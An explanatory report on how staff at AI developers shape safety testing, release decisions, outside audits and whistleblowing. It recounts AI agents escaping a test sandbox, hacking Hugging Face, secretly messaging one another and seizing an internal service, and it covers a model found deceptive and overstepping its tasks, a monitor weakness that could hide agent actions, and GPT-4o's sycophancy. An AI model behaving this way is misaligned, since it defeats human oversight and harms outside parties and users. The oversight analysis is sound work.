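# How employees of AI developers press for safety testing, open publication and whistleblower protection

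## Who decides on a release, and where employees can influence the decision

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability available. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which all employ safety staff to test models for danger, reduce it or set rules for handling it. Some of these staff and their colleagues in other jobs have tried to change what their employers release, how they test it, what they publish and how they treat people who object. Much of this pressure stays inside the company, but some reaches the public through open letters, resignations and whistleblowers. Whistleblowers are people who report wrongdoing or danger at their workplace, either internally or to outsiders.

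Executives decide whether to release a model, under a procedure that the company has written. Developers publish the outline of that procedure in a safety framework, which states which dangerous abilities the company tests for and what it will do if a model has them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compares the frameworks of the twelve companies that had published one by then. Stelling and colleagues note that California's SB 53 now requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million when a company violates its own, though what counts as a violation was still unclear when they wrote.

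### From training to release

OpenAI divides a model's development and release into three stages. In research, the company trains and tests the model inside sandboxes, computing environments that restrict what it can reach. In internal deployment, OpenAI's own employees use it for practical work. In external deployment, customers get access to it. A model must pass a safety review to advance from one stage to the next, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

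GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, took this path. In July, OpenAI agents had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, after sandboxing failed to contain them. OpenAI immediately paused research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access, and checked each kind of work before resuming it. For two weeks, it also stopped reinforcement learning, the part of training in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks, on the latest models it meant to deploy. Its largest planned run of this kind was still on hold on 18 August, when OpenAI described these steps in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

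Pre-deployment testing means measuring a model's abilities, faults and safeguards before customers, or the company's own staff, use it widely. In automated tests, the model works through a set of tasks, and the company decides in advance which scores will suggest danger. In red-teaming, testers try to make the model misbehave or cause harm. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), staff test for dangerous capabilities in biology and chemistry, in cybersecurity, and in speeding up AI research. Each area has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model at High significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A model at Critical creates a new kind of threat.

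Staff compile the results into a Capabilities Report and send it to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee of OpenAI leaders from several departments. The group can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for deeper research, such as a laboratory study or a test by an outside evaluator. If the model may have crossed a threshold, the group also receives a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways the harm could occur, the protections against each, the evidence that they work and the remaining risk. The group can then recommend release, request more evidence, or propose stronger safeguards or narrower terms of release.

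Astra became a matter for the committee in early August. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, after internal tests and expert assessments, it could not rule out that the model had Critical cyber capability. Before employees could use the model widely as a coding agent, it had to pass alignment tests (checks that it behaves as its makers intend) and go through a period of restricted use. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rated the model Critical because, with the right tools, it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop attacks on them without a person guiding each step.

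OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days later with a system card, a report describing a model's tests and their results. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's refusals) and behaviour with users under 18, among other topics. It reports that Astra resisted misuse better than its predecessor, but that misbehaviour was harder to detect from its written reasoning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes this decline as one of the most important facts about the launch.

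The Astra case also shows how much discretion a company keeps under its own rules. OpenAI's April 2025 framework commits it to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, which OpenAI itself writes. The company had expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. In August 2026, when Astra may already have reached that level, OpenAI paused many Astra workloads, let others continue under new controls and announced that the framework would change. In late September, after the release, it was still working on a framework to codify its new training practices, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Because the April 2025 text set no Critical standard, an employee who thought the company had moved too fast could not have cited one.

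### Who advises, who decides and who can overrule

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group advises "OpenAI Leadership", meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, who makes every final decision, including whether to launch and how much remaining risk to accept. Leadership may decide without the group's participation, and the framework explicitly denies the group the power to "filibuster". Leadership also appoints the group's chair and members to one-year terms, so a member who objects to a launch depends on the person they are objecting to for reappointment.

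The group still has some influence. It decides whether the framework covers a model when that is in doubt, and coverage matters. In April 2025, the day before the current version of the framework came out, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card on the ground that it was not a frontier model, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. OpenAI has also committed to documenting the group's decisions and reasoning, so if an executive overrules the group, there should be a record of what it decided and why.

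OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports from executives. It is a committee of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, and the board may reverse a decision if it finds that necessary. Sam Altman, the chief executive, sat on an earlier version of the committee. He left in September 2024, when the committee gained the power to delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's new safety board has more power and no Sam Altman*. Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the committee. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation added Paul Christiano, who had led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021. The published procedure has the committee oversee launches but doesn't require it to approve each one, so its oversight depends heavily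 on what its members ask to see and who tells them to ask.

Anthropic gives a single officer a share in the decision. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy as it stood in 2025, the Responsible Scaling Officer's duties included approving training and deployment decisions. The officer could therefore withhold approval, which an adviser cannot do. Stelling and colleagues looked for a dedicated executive risk officer in the twelve frameworks and found that only Anthropic documented a similar position in detail.

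Google DeepMind has spread the task over several bodies. Its Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 left approval of the response to a dangerous capability to corporate governance bodies, and gave two Google DeepMind councils and one Google-wide compliance council as examples. It did not specify which of them would act in a given case. Stelling and colleagues found that most frameworks are similarly unclear about who has the final decision or a veto, and the median score for risk governance was 20%. The scores are for documents, and a company's practice may be better or worse.

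### Voice, exit and what gives them force

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman supplied the usual terms for what dissatisfied members of an organisation can do: object from within (voice) or leave (exit). The possibility of exit strengthens voice, because managers listen more closely to people they might lose. But where leaving is easy, the people who care most tend to go first, and the organisation loses the critics who would have pressed hardest for change.

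OpenAI's history fits both parts of the argument. Former OpenAI safety staff founded Anthropic, which then competed with OpenAI for researchers. In 2024 several of OpenAI's remaining safety leaders left, and the company moved its head of preparedness, Aleksander Mądry, to other work. A former senior employee, speaking anonymously, told Obsolete that Mądry had at one point been the only person in a safety-focused role with any real power. This is one person's judgement, but it describes the kind of loss Hirschman had in mind.

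Employees' most obvious source of leverage is their scarce skill. Few people can train or test a frontier model, rivals want to hire them, and a team that walks out can set back a project. Unlike outsiders, employees also know which tests the company ran, which it skipped, and how confident the testers were when they signed off, so they can say whether the company kept its published promises.

When employees have a formal role in approval, the company has to get their input before it can proceed. The staff who write a Capabilities Report choose which doubts go into it. Some employees can also stop work directly. OpenAI said in August 2026 that when its monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams, who must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This authority covers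 a training run or a test, but no comparable rule lets the same people stop a product launch.

Safety staff's influence on a release also depends on whom they report to. In July 2026 OpenAI placed its safety teams under a vice president of research and safety, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026). Mark Chen, the chief research officer, said this would give safety work an earlier and more direct role in launch decisions. It may, but it also makes one executive responsible for both research progress and the teams that check it.

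As a last resort, an employee can take a concern outside the company by speaking to journalists, legislators or regulators, or by resigning with a statement. The company then has to respond to customers and lawmakers, whereas it could have ignored an internal memo. The possibility that an employee will do this can give an internal objection more weight.

### What weakens staff influence

Executives have the final say on a release, which limits employees' influence. The executive who decides can overrule a safety team even when the team is right, unanimous and well placed to influence the decision.

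That person can reply that holding a model back protects nobody if a rival will release a similar one anyway. OpenAI's framework includes a version of this argument. If another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements, provided that it has rigorously confirmed the facts, judges that the change would not meaningfully raise overall risk, announces the change publicly and stays more protective than the rival. These conditions are stricter than a simple right to match competitors, but Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors could lower standards across the industry. Competition also leaves less time for anyone to object. Chen acknowledged in the July memo, as reported by PYMNTS, that OpenAI was training models much faster and that its release cycles had become much shorter. But competition between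 developers also leads to outside job offers, which make employees' threats to leave credible.

Confidentiality can keep employees from learning enough to object. A former employee told Obsolete in April 2025 that details of OpenAI's safety procedures were "very siloed", and that it was hard to tell what the company had promised or whether it had done it. The framework OpenAI published the same day lets employees request a summary of test results and of the advisory group's recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information. Confidentiality also means that employees with the best evidence may not be free to show it outside the company. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, who then wrote openly to the board and both safety committees, warning that the dismissals could discourage colleagues from speaking about risks. OpenAI replied that they had broken its rules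 on sensitive information and that the decision had nothing to do with raising concerns, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*.

Frontier developers also pay staff partly in shares or similar rights. This does not prevent employees from objecting, but it gives even worried ones a personal stake in the company's success. Vested equity, the part already earned, can be worth far more than a year's salary, and a delayed launch or a public scandal may reduce its value. While a company's shares do not trade on an exchange, the employer also has a large say in when staff may sell.

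### One decision, or the rules for later ones

An employee can try to change a single release decision. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, due in October, because internal tests had found that it behaved more deceptively than its predecessor and tended to go beyond the tasks it was authorised to perform. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (quoted in Rai (2026), *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Such a decision covers only one model, so the case has to be argued again for the next.

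Changing the rules reaches further than objecting to a particular experiment, because a rule also covers work that no one has objected to. Since the summer of 2026, OpenAI has required its new monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that use tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. OpenAI attributed its stricter approach to the Hugging Face incident and to Astra's early results. Staff had some influence because they produced those results, but the company did not describe the change as a response to staff demands.

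A company can also loosen its rules, which affects every later launch but attracts less notice than a dispute over a single one. Obsolete reported that when OpenAI published its current framework in 2025, Steven Adler, a former safety researcher there, welcomed the update overall. But he pointed out that the company had dropped an earlier promise to test versions of its models specially trained for risky fields such as bioengineering.

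Few employees at OpenAI can formally propose a rule change. In May 2026 the company published the *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document on its legal obligations, and said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). The advisory group, five senior officers and the executive leadership may propose amendments to the companion document, so a researcher outside that circle has to persuade someone in it. Material amendments go to the Safety and Security Committee for oversight, and OpenAI must publish them with its reasons within 30 days. For changes to the Preparedness Framework, as for launches, the advisory group makes a recommendation and the chief executive or a delegate decides.

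## Safety tests before release: how results can stop, delay or fail to affect a launch

Executives learn about a new model's dangers mainly from tests that their own safety staff design and run. If the company never tests for a danger, tests a different version of the model from the one it releases, or leaves too little time for testing, the executives will get a report that contains no reason to delay the launch, even if the testers privately suspect a problem.

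### The steps of a test programme

A testing programme starts with a list of dangers, and if a company removes one, no result about it can delay a launch. In April 2025 OpenAI dropped persuasion, a model's ability to change what people believe, from the dangers its framework tracks, and said it would handle the problem through its usage rules and other measures. Safety staff have pressed companies to test for more. The three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 urged it to preserve people's ability to monitor how models behave, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, and OpenAI replied that it strongly agreed with their recommendations. Acting on this recommendation would mean measuring monitorability, or how far people can detect what a model is doing or intending, in every new model.

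Staff set the thresholds before testing because a team that knows both the score and the launch date can easily persuade itself to accept the score. Even a threshold set in advance may leave the launch decision open. OpenAI could at first say only that it could not rule out the Critical level for GPT-6 Astra, and a company can treat a result like that as a reason to stop or to run more tests.

Testers also need the right version of the model. Early tests can catch a fault while there is still time to retrain, but developers keep adjusting a model until shortly before release, so customers will get a slightly different version. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that surveys AI companies on safety, that it had given outside assessors early access to its o3 model. A former member of OpenAI's technical staff told the Financial Times in April 2025 that releasing a version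 other than the one tested was bad practice, and OpenAI answered that the two versions were basically identical. For GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had access to the final version, a second version without the usual restrictions, and the model's raw written reasoning.

Red-teamers look for faults that a fixed set of tasks misses, but some faults appear only when people give a model long, ordinary work. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, an OpenAI post of July 2026, describes a model that the company had trained to work on one problem for a long time. Employees had begun using it on a limited scale when they saw failures that the pre-deployment tests had not caught. OpenAI suspended access and built new tests from the failures. Evidence from staff use after the formal tests therefore stopped a deployment, though an internal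 one.

Safeguards also need testing, because a dangerous ability matters less if the protections around it work. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher into OpenAI to attack the system that monitors its AI agents. They found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI said it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but the two nonprofits had not checked the repairs.

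A developer may publish the written report on its safety tests late or not at all. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a model card, its equivalent of a system card, about three weeks later. Google said the first release had been experimental. OpenAI published no card for GPT-4.1. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, described system cards at the time as the industry's main tool for showing what testing a company had done, but no American law then required one. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish a report on a new frontier model by the time they deploy it. Even if the testing was done on time, a late card keeps outsiders, and employees who were not on the testing team, from comparing the results with the company's promises while they can still contest the launch.

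The last step is to advise the people who decide whether to release the model. A clear test result can settle that decision, as when OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026. More often, the result is ambiguous and other departments are already working towards a release date.

### Commitments that companies later loosened

If a test result would require a company to stop, the company can comply or change the requirement. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, committed the company to pause training if it did not have safeguards ready for a model's abilities. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced that commitment. TIME reported that under the new version, the company would delay development only if its leaders thought both that Anthropic was ahead in the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told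 the magazine that stopping would help nobody while competitors continued.

In exchange, Anthropic added regular public Risk Reports and a published plan of its safety work. But under the old rule, a tester at Anthropic could say that training had to stop because the safeguards were not ready. Now the tester must also persuade the leadership about the state of the AI race, on which a safety researcher has no special standing.

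Anthropic had loosened a standard on a smaller scale in May 2025. About a week before it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it held to its third level of security, it dropped the requirement that this level withstand theft by employees who already had access to the systems handling the model. The company may have had sound technical reasons, because defending against such insiders is very hard. But changing a standard just before it first applies weakens the point of setting it in advance. OpenAI had also loosened its framework a month earlier, by removing a promise to test specially trained versions of its models.

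### How long testers get

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it gave staff and outside groups to test its latest models from months to days. Testers of GPT-4, released in 2023, had six months, according to people the newspaper spoke to. Some testers of o3 were to get less than a week. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous abilities became apparent only two months into testing.

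OpenAI replied that it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation, and that it tested thoroughly for catastrophic risks. Johannes Heidecke, then its head of safety systems, said the company balanced speed and thoroughness well. METR, an outside tester of o3, wrote that it had worked in a relatively short time with simple tools, and that more effort would probably have produced better performance from the model. The Washington Post had reported a similar case in July 2024, when employees said OpenAI had squeezed the tests of GPT-4o into a single week. OpenAI denied cutting corners.

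Both sides may be right, because automation speeds up some parts of testing more than others. It lets a company run thousands of trials overnight, and a test that once took a month may now take a day. It helps less when a tester notices something odd and needs three weeks to find the explanation. Six months for GPT-4 is also a high benchmark, because OpenAI was testing a far more capable kind of model than it had sold before and had fewer ready-made tests at the time.

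The evidence for 2026 consists mostly of dates. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after announcing that the model might have Critical cyber capability. Internal tests and expert assessments had come before the announcement, so the 27 days don't measure total testing time. They also don't show how long any one tester had with the final version. The review of OpenAI's agent monitoring took three weeks. Longer assessments began in the autumn, including one of six weeks and another of four months, but they examine training and internal use, and no launch is being held for them. OpenAI says its release cycles have become much shorter, so testers probably still have less time between a finished model and its launch than GPT-4's testers had.

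### What a clean result proves

When a model passes every trial of a test, the team can work out how high the true failure rate could still be. If the model fails on a fraction *p* of requests and the trials are independent, the chance that it passes all *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives approximately −ln(0.05)/*n*, or about 3/*n*, when *n* is large. This is the 95% upper bound. If the true rate were higher, the model would have had less than a 5% chance of passing every trial.

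| Clean trials | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures allowed in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

The true rate may be far below the bound, or zero. But a team with 3,000 clean trials cannot rule out that the model fails a thousand times in a million uses, and a popular model handles a million requests very quickly. A thousand rude answers would be a nuisance, but a thousand usable instructions for a weapon would be a disaster. A single failure among the 3,000 trials raises the bound to about 0.16%, so a team that dismisses it as a glitch would report a bound about a third too low.

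Real tests often break the assumptions behind this calculation. The trials must be independent, but 3,000 trials made from 300 questions, each reworded ten times, may give the team little more information than 300 would. The test must also catch every failure. If it catches only half of them, the bound doubles to 6/*n*. The bound holds only for the version tested, so a company that adjusts the model afterwards has to assume that the change did no harm or run the trials again.

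Above all, the tests must be representative of later use. OpenAI's long-running model passed its tests and then failed when employees used it, because the tests did not include the kind of work they gave it. Attackers make the problem worse because they search for a request that gets through rather than picking requests at random. Ordinary tests, however many are run, can't put an upper limit on how often attackers succeed. Developers therefore need red-teamers as well as automated tests, and red-teamers need time to search.

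### The July 2026 Hugging Face incident

Testing can also cause harm. In July 2026 OpenAI was running cybersecurity tests on several models, in particular a research model it never meant to release. The models' task was to break into software. To measure their full abilities, OpenAI ran them without the safeguards it uses in the versions for customers. The models escaped the isolated test environment and, by 13 July, had broken into Hugging Face's systems while looking for ways to pass the tests. They ran code on 41 of its production machines and downloaded four private code repositories, according to the technical report OpenAI published in August.

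Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). OpenAI's security monitoring detected unusual activity three days later. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) took responsibility and said its Safety and Security Committee would oversee a review.

The test was partly at fault. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another came from that group. Some of these tasks were impossible, and the agents kept trying instead of giving up. When OpenAI later repeated the test with the instructions and software that surround the model in ChatGPT, the tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold. Results from the bare model, without these additions,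 are therefore a poor guide to how often customers would see such behaviour, but the bare model was the one running on OpenAI's own network.

OpenAI already had a system that checked models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, and used it on many training runs but not on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the version in place by late August would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models got into Hugging Face.

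OpenAI's account also shows that staff saw signs of trouble weeks earlier. In late May an internal team noticed an agent leaving messages for other agents and reaching the internet where it should not have. On 27 June a security alert led responders to a run of the same cybersecurity test, but on-call staff advised that OpenAI did not need to stop the run. After an outage on 4 July, responders found that agents had taken over an internal service. OpenAI repaired the service and restarted the tests on 7 July, when the response leaders still did not understand that the agents were communicating. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, it should have responded sooner to some of the early signs.

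Staff made these observations, but OpenAI's account of those weeks does not mention anyone who asked to stop the tests and was overruled. The only staff advice it records was to continue. The main failure seems to have been that one team did not learn what another knew. To prevent the break-in, an employee with the authority to halt a run would also have needed to know what the team in May had seen.

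METR's report doesn't show whether anyone gave a stronger warning. For the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) studied the models' conduct, but their agreement with OpenAI excluded the earlier episodes in training and the company's handling of the incident. Several OpenAI researchers told them that the models had been setting up improvised message boards since at least May. They report that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that roughly 700 of them joined the attack.

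After the incident, OpenAI began writing clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve its restart. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three companies during cybersecurity tests, after a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet, Lau and colleagues report. In November, California sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general called the Hugging Face break-in one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

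### What outside evaluators may see and publish

An outside evaluator can catch problems that a developer's staff have missed and disclose findings that staff are not allowed to make public. OpenAI said in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that outside assessments check its safety claims, guard against blind spots and make risks more visible. Whether an assessment does so depends on the terms the evaluator agrees to. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve what it published.

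For the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI first gave two METR employees and one from Redwood two days at its offices. They used the time to identify what was missing from the data, and OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in all. They read about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning and spoke in some depth with nine researchers. They could not query the model mainly responsible, which OpenAI had locked away, or search the company's systems themselves. OpenAI paid no fee but supplied computing credits worth about $400,000.

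OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report by Wijk and colleagues, except a general description of the scope and terms. They say the report marks every removal that was important to their conclusions. They also acknowledge that there was so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which made mistakes. While editing, they were aware that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting reviewers again, though they stand by their conclusions. This problem will remain as long as companies can choose whether to be reviewed.

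Blumenthal (2026), a US senator, wrote to Sam Altman on 9 September that he was troubled by reports that OpenAI had restricted independent auditing of the failures. On 12 September Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access"; Anthropic had already made a similar pledge. Ten days after Altman's promise, OpenAI published principles for assessors, which included giving the company time to fix a problem before anyone published it (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*).

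Anthropic began to carry out its pledge on 15 October, when it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had started work. Six METR employees have office space, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, but they cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the model's architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings. It can demand narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public without revealing the content, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic gives its other evaluators fewer privileges. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing one chapter of a Risk Report, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

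OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with four organisations:

- Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to examine whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
- Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's own alignment tests.
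- Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, is helping to monitor and correct training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers.

These assessors get access to unreleased models, training data and monitoring records, far more than outside testers had in 2025 but still less than an employee has. OpenAI approves in advance which staff Apollo may talk to. If anyone else approaches the assessors, the assessors must inform OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, as Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, objects in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026)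 that a company under investigation should not set the terms.

The rule about conversations matters most to staff. An employee who thinks a test was inadequate might prefer to tell an assessor privately, but under these terms OpenAI would hear of it first. Apollo may publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal, according to the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). This gives OpenAI a reason to confirm what is true but does little to protect the employee.

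Tomek Korbak, one of the three dismissed researchers and OpenAI's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation, said Altman had overpromised and the company wanted to "quietly walk back" the promise. OpenAI says that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Mowshowitz, a writer who follows the industry closely, welcomes the programme and the choice of assessors but concludes that the programme falls short of the September pledge. Judging by the published terms, he is right. The METR team at Anthropic has the arrangement closest to what Altman described.

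### The White House accord and its December deadline

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for four layers of control: monitoring of models during training and deployment, an internal team that checks whether the monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives the reports. The accord creates no legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

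The third layer could strengthen the position of safety staff, because an auditor who reports to a board committee gives them a way around an executive who has dismissed their results. The text does not specify how much the auditor must see. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the text names no common auditor and prescribes no test method, so each company picks its own reviewer and negotiates its own terms.

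On 3 December the White House set deadlines for the six companies, which agreed to form the internal team and hire the outside auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Two of them already had evaluators at work or under contract. OpenAI signed its four agreements in November and says that they support its commitments under the accord, though it has agreed only provisionally to a second METR assessment, which would cover its monitoring. Anthropic has METR on site and is working with SecureBio and with Accenture's AI business, Faculty. CNA's report does not name an auditor for Google, Meta, Nvidia or SpaceX.

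## Staff objections to particular decisions, and what followed

Employees raise many objections without a failed test to support them. An employee may feel that a model behaves oddly, that a product is unsafe to sell or that the company should call the police, and must then persuade someone who has reasons not to act. In most of the cases described here, customers, journalists or governments were also pressing the company, so the objection may have contributed little to any change that followed.

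### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI rolled out a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users, according to the company's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. A model's tendency to please users at the expense of good advice is usually called sycophancy. OpenAI began withdrawing the new version on 28 April and published an unusually frank review, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May.

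The fault came from training. Reinforcement learning uses several reward signals to score a model's answers, and the update added one based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People often approve of answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believes that the new signal, combined with other changes, weakened the main signal, which had limited flattery. Each change had looked beneficial when staff tested it alone.

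Before launch, the model did well on automated tests of its abilities and personality, and the small group of users who tried it in a comparison with the old version liked it. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. OpenAI also had in-house experts talk to each new model at length, which staff informally call a "vibe check". Some of these experts reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but none of the experts explicitly identified it, and OpenAI had no pre-launch test for it.

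OpenAI had to weigh a few testers' impressions against favourable measurements, and it launched the update. By Sunday 27 April the company could see that the model was misbehaving. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and started restoring the previous version the next day. In its review, OpenAI called the launch "the wrong call" and said the testers had noticed something that its measurements had not shown. It did not name the testers or the person who made the decision to launch.

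OpenAI then changed its launch rules. Behaviour problems such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality can now block a launch, just as other safety risks can. OpenAI committed to blocking a launch based on indirect measurements or testers' judgement, even when trial users like the model. It also promised to test for sycophancy before release, let volunteers try some models early, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations.

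The testers' doubts did not stop the launch, and OpenAI withdrew the model after watching how people used it and reading their feedback. The doubts did influence the new rules, because OpenAI cited them as a reason for the change. This is the most direct evidence in any of the cases that staff judgement altered a rule, though OpenAI accepted the point only after a public failure. The rule leaves much unspecified, including how many testers must object and how strongly. OpenAI's later decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra did not settle these questions, because internal tests had measured that model's deceptiveness and OpenAI did not have to rely on testers' impressions.

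### Shane Jones and Microsoft's image generator

In November 2023, Shane Jones, a software engineering lead at Microsoft, began testing the company's Copilot Designer, an image generator that runs on OpenAI's DALL-E 3 model. He found that harmless prompts could produce harmful images. "Car accident", for example, sometimes produced a sexualised image of a woman. He also got images of violence and underage drinking.

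Jones first reported this to Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI and to executives in charge of the tool, according to SiliconANGLE (2024). Microsoft advised him to take the matter to OpenAI, which he did. In December he posted an open letter to OpenAI on LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns. By his account, a manager told him that Microsoft's lawyers demanded he remove it, and he reluctantly did. He then briefed US Senate staff and the attorney general of Washington state. On 6 March 2024 he wrote to Microsoft's board and to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection regulator (O'Brien, 2024, *Microsoft whistleblower sounds alarm on offensive, harmful imagery*). Jones wanted Microsoft to take the tool off the market until it was safer. Microsoft replied that it appreciated his work and had recommended that he use its internal reporting channels.

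Microsoft kept the tool available but blocked some of the prompts within days. Copilot Designer began refusing to draw children or teenagers as assassins with assault rifles, and warned users that they would lose access after repeated violations. It still produced images of violent car crashes and images that might infringe Disney's copyright, according to The Decoder (2024). A Microsoft spokesperson said in a statement reproduced by Neowin that the company was continuously adjusting its safety filters, and did not credit Jones.

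The timing suggests that Jones's publicity worked where his internal reports had not. He had spent three months raising the problem inside the company, and the new blocks appeared the week he wrote to the regulator and the television network CNBC repeated his tests. But Microsoft had other reasons to act. Google had just suspended its Gemini chatbot's ability to make pictures of people after a public outcry, so every company with an image generator could expect scrutiny. The fix was also cheap. Jones pointed out that ChatGPT used the same OpenAI model with better safeguards, which already prevented many of the images he had complained about. Microsoft did not take the product off the market, which would have cost it far more.

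### The British Columbia school shooting

On 10 February 2026 Jesse Van Rootselaar, aged 18, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at a secondary school, and then killed herself. In June 2025 OpenAI's automated systems had flagged her ChatGPT account over conversations about gun violence. The company had closed the account but had not told the police.

The Wall Street Journal reported after the shooting that about a dozen OpenAI employees had debated what to do. According to The Standard's summary of that report, some of them saw signs of real-world violence and urged the company's leaders to alert the authorities, but the leaders declined. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town where OpenAI failed to alert police*, summarised the same report as saying that the group itself decided against alerting them. Executives overruled staff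 only in The Standard's version.

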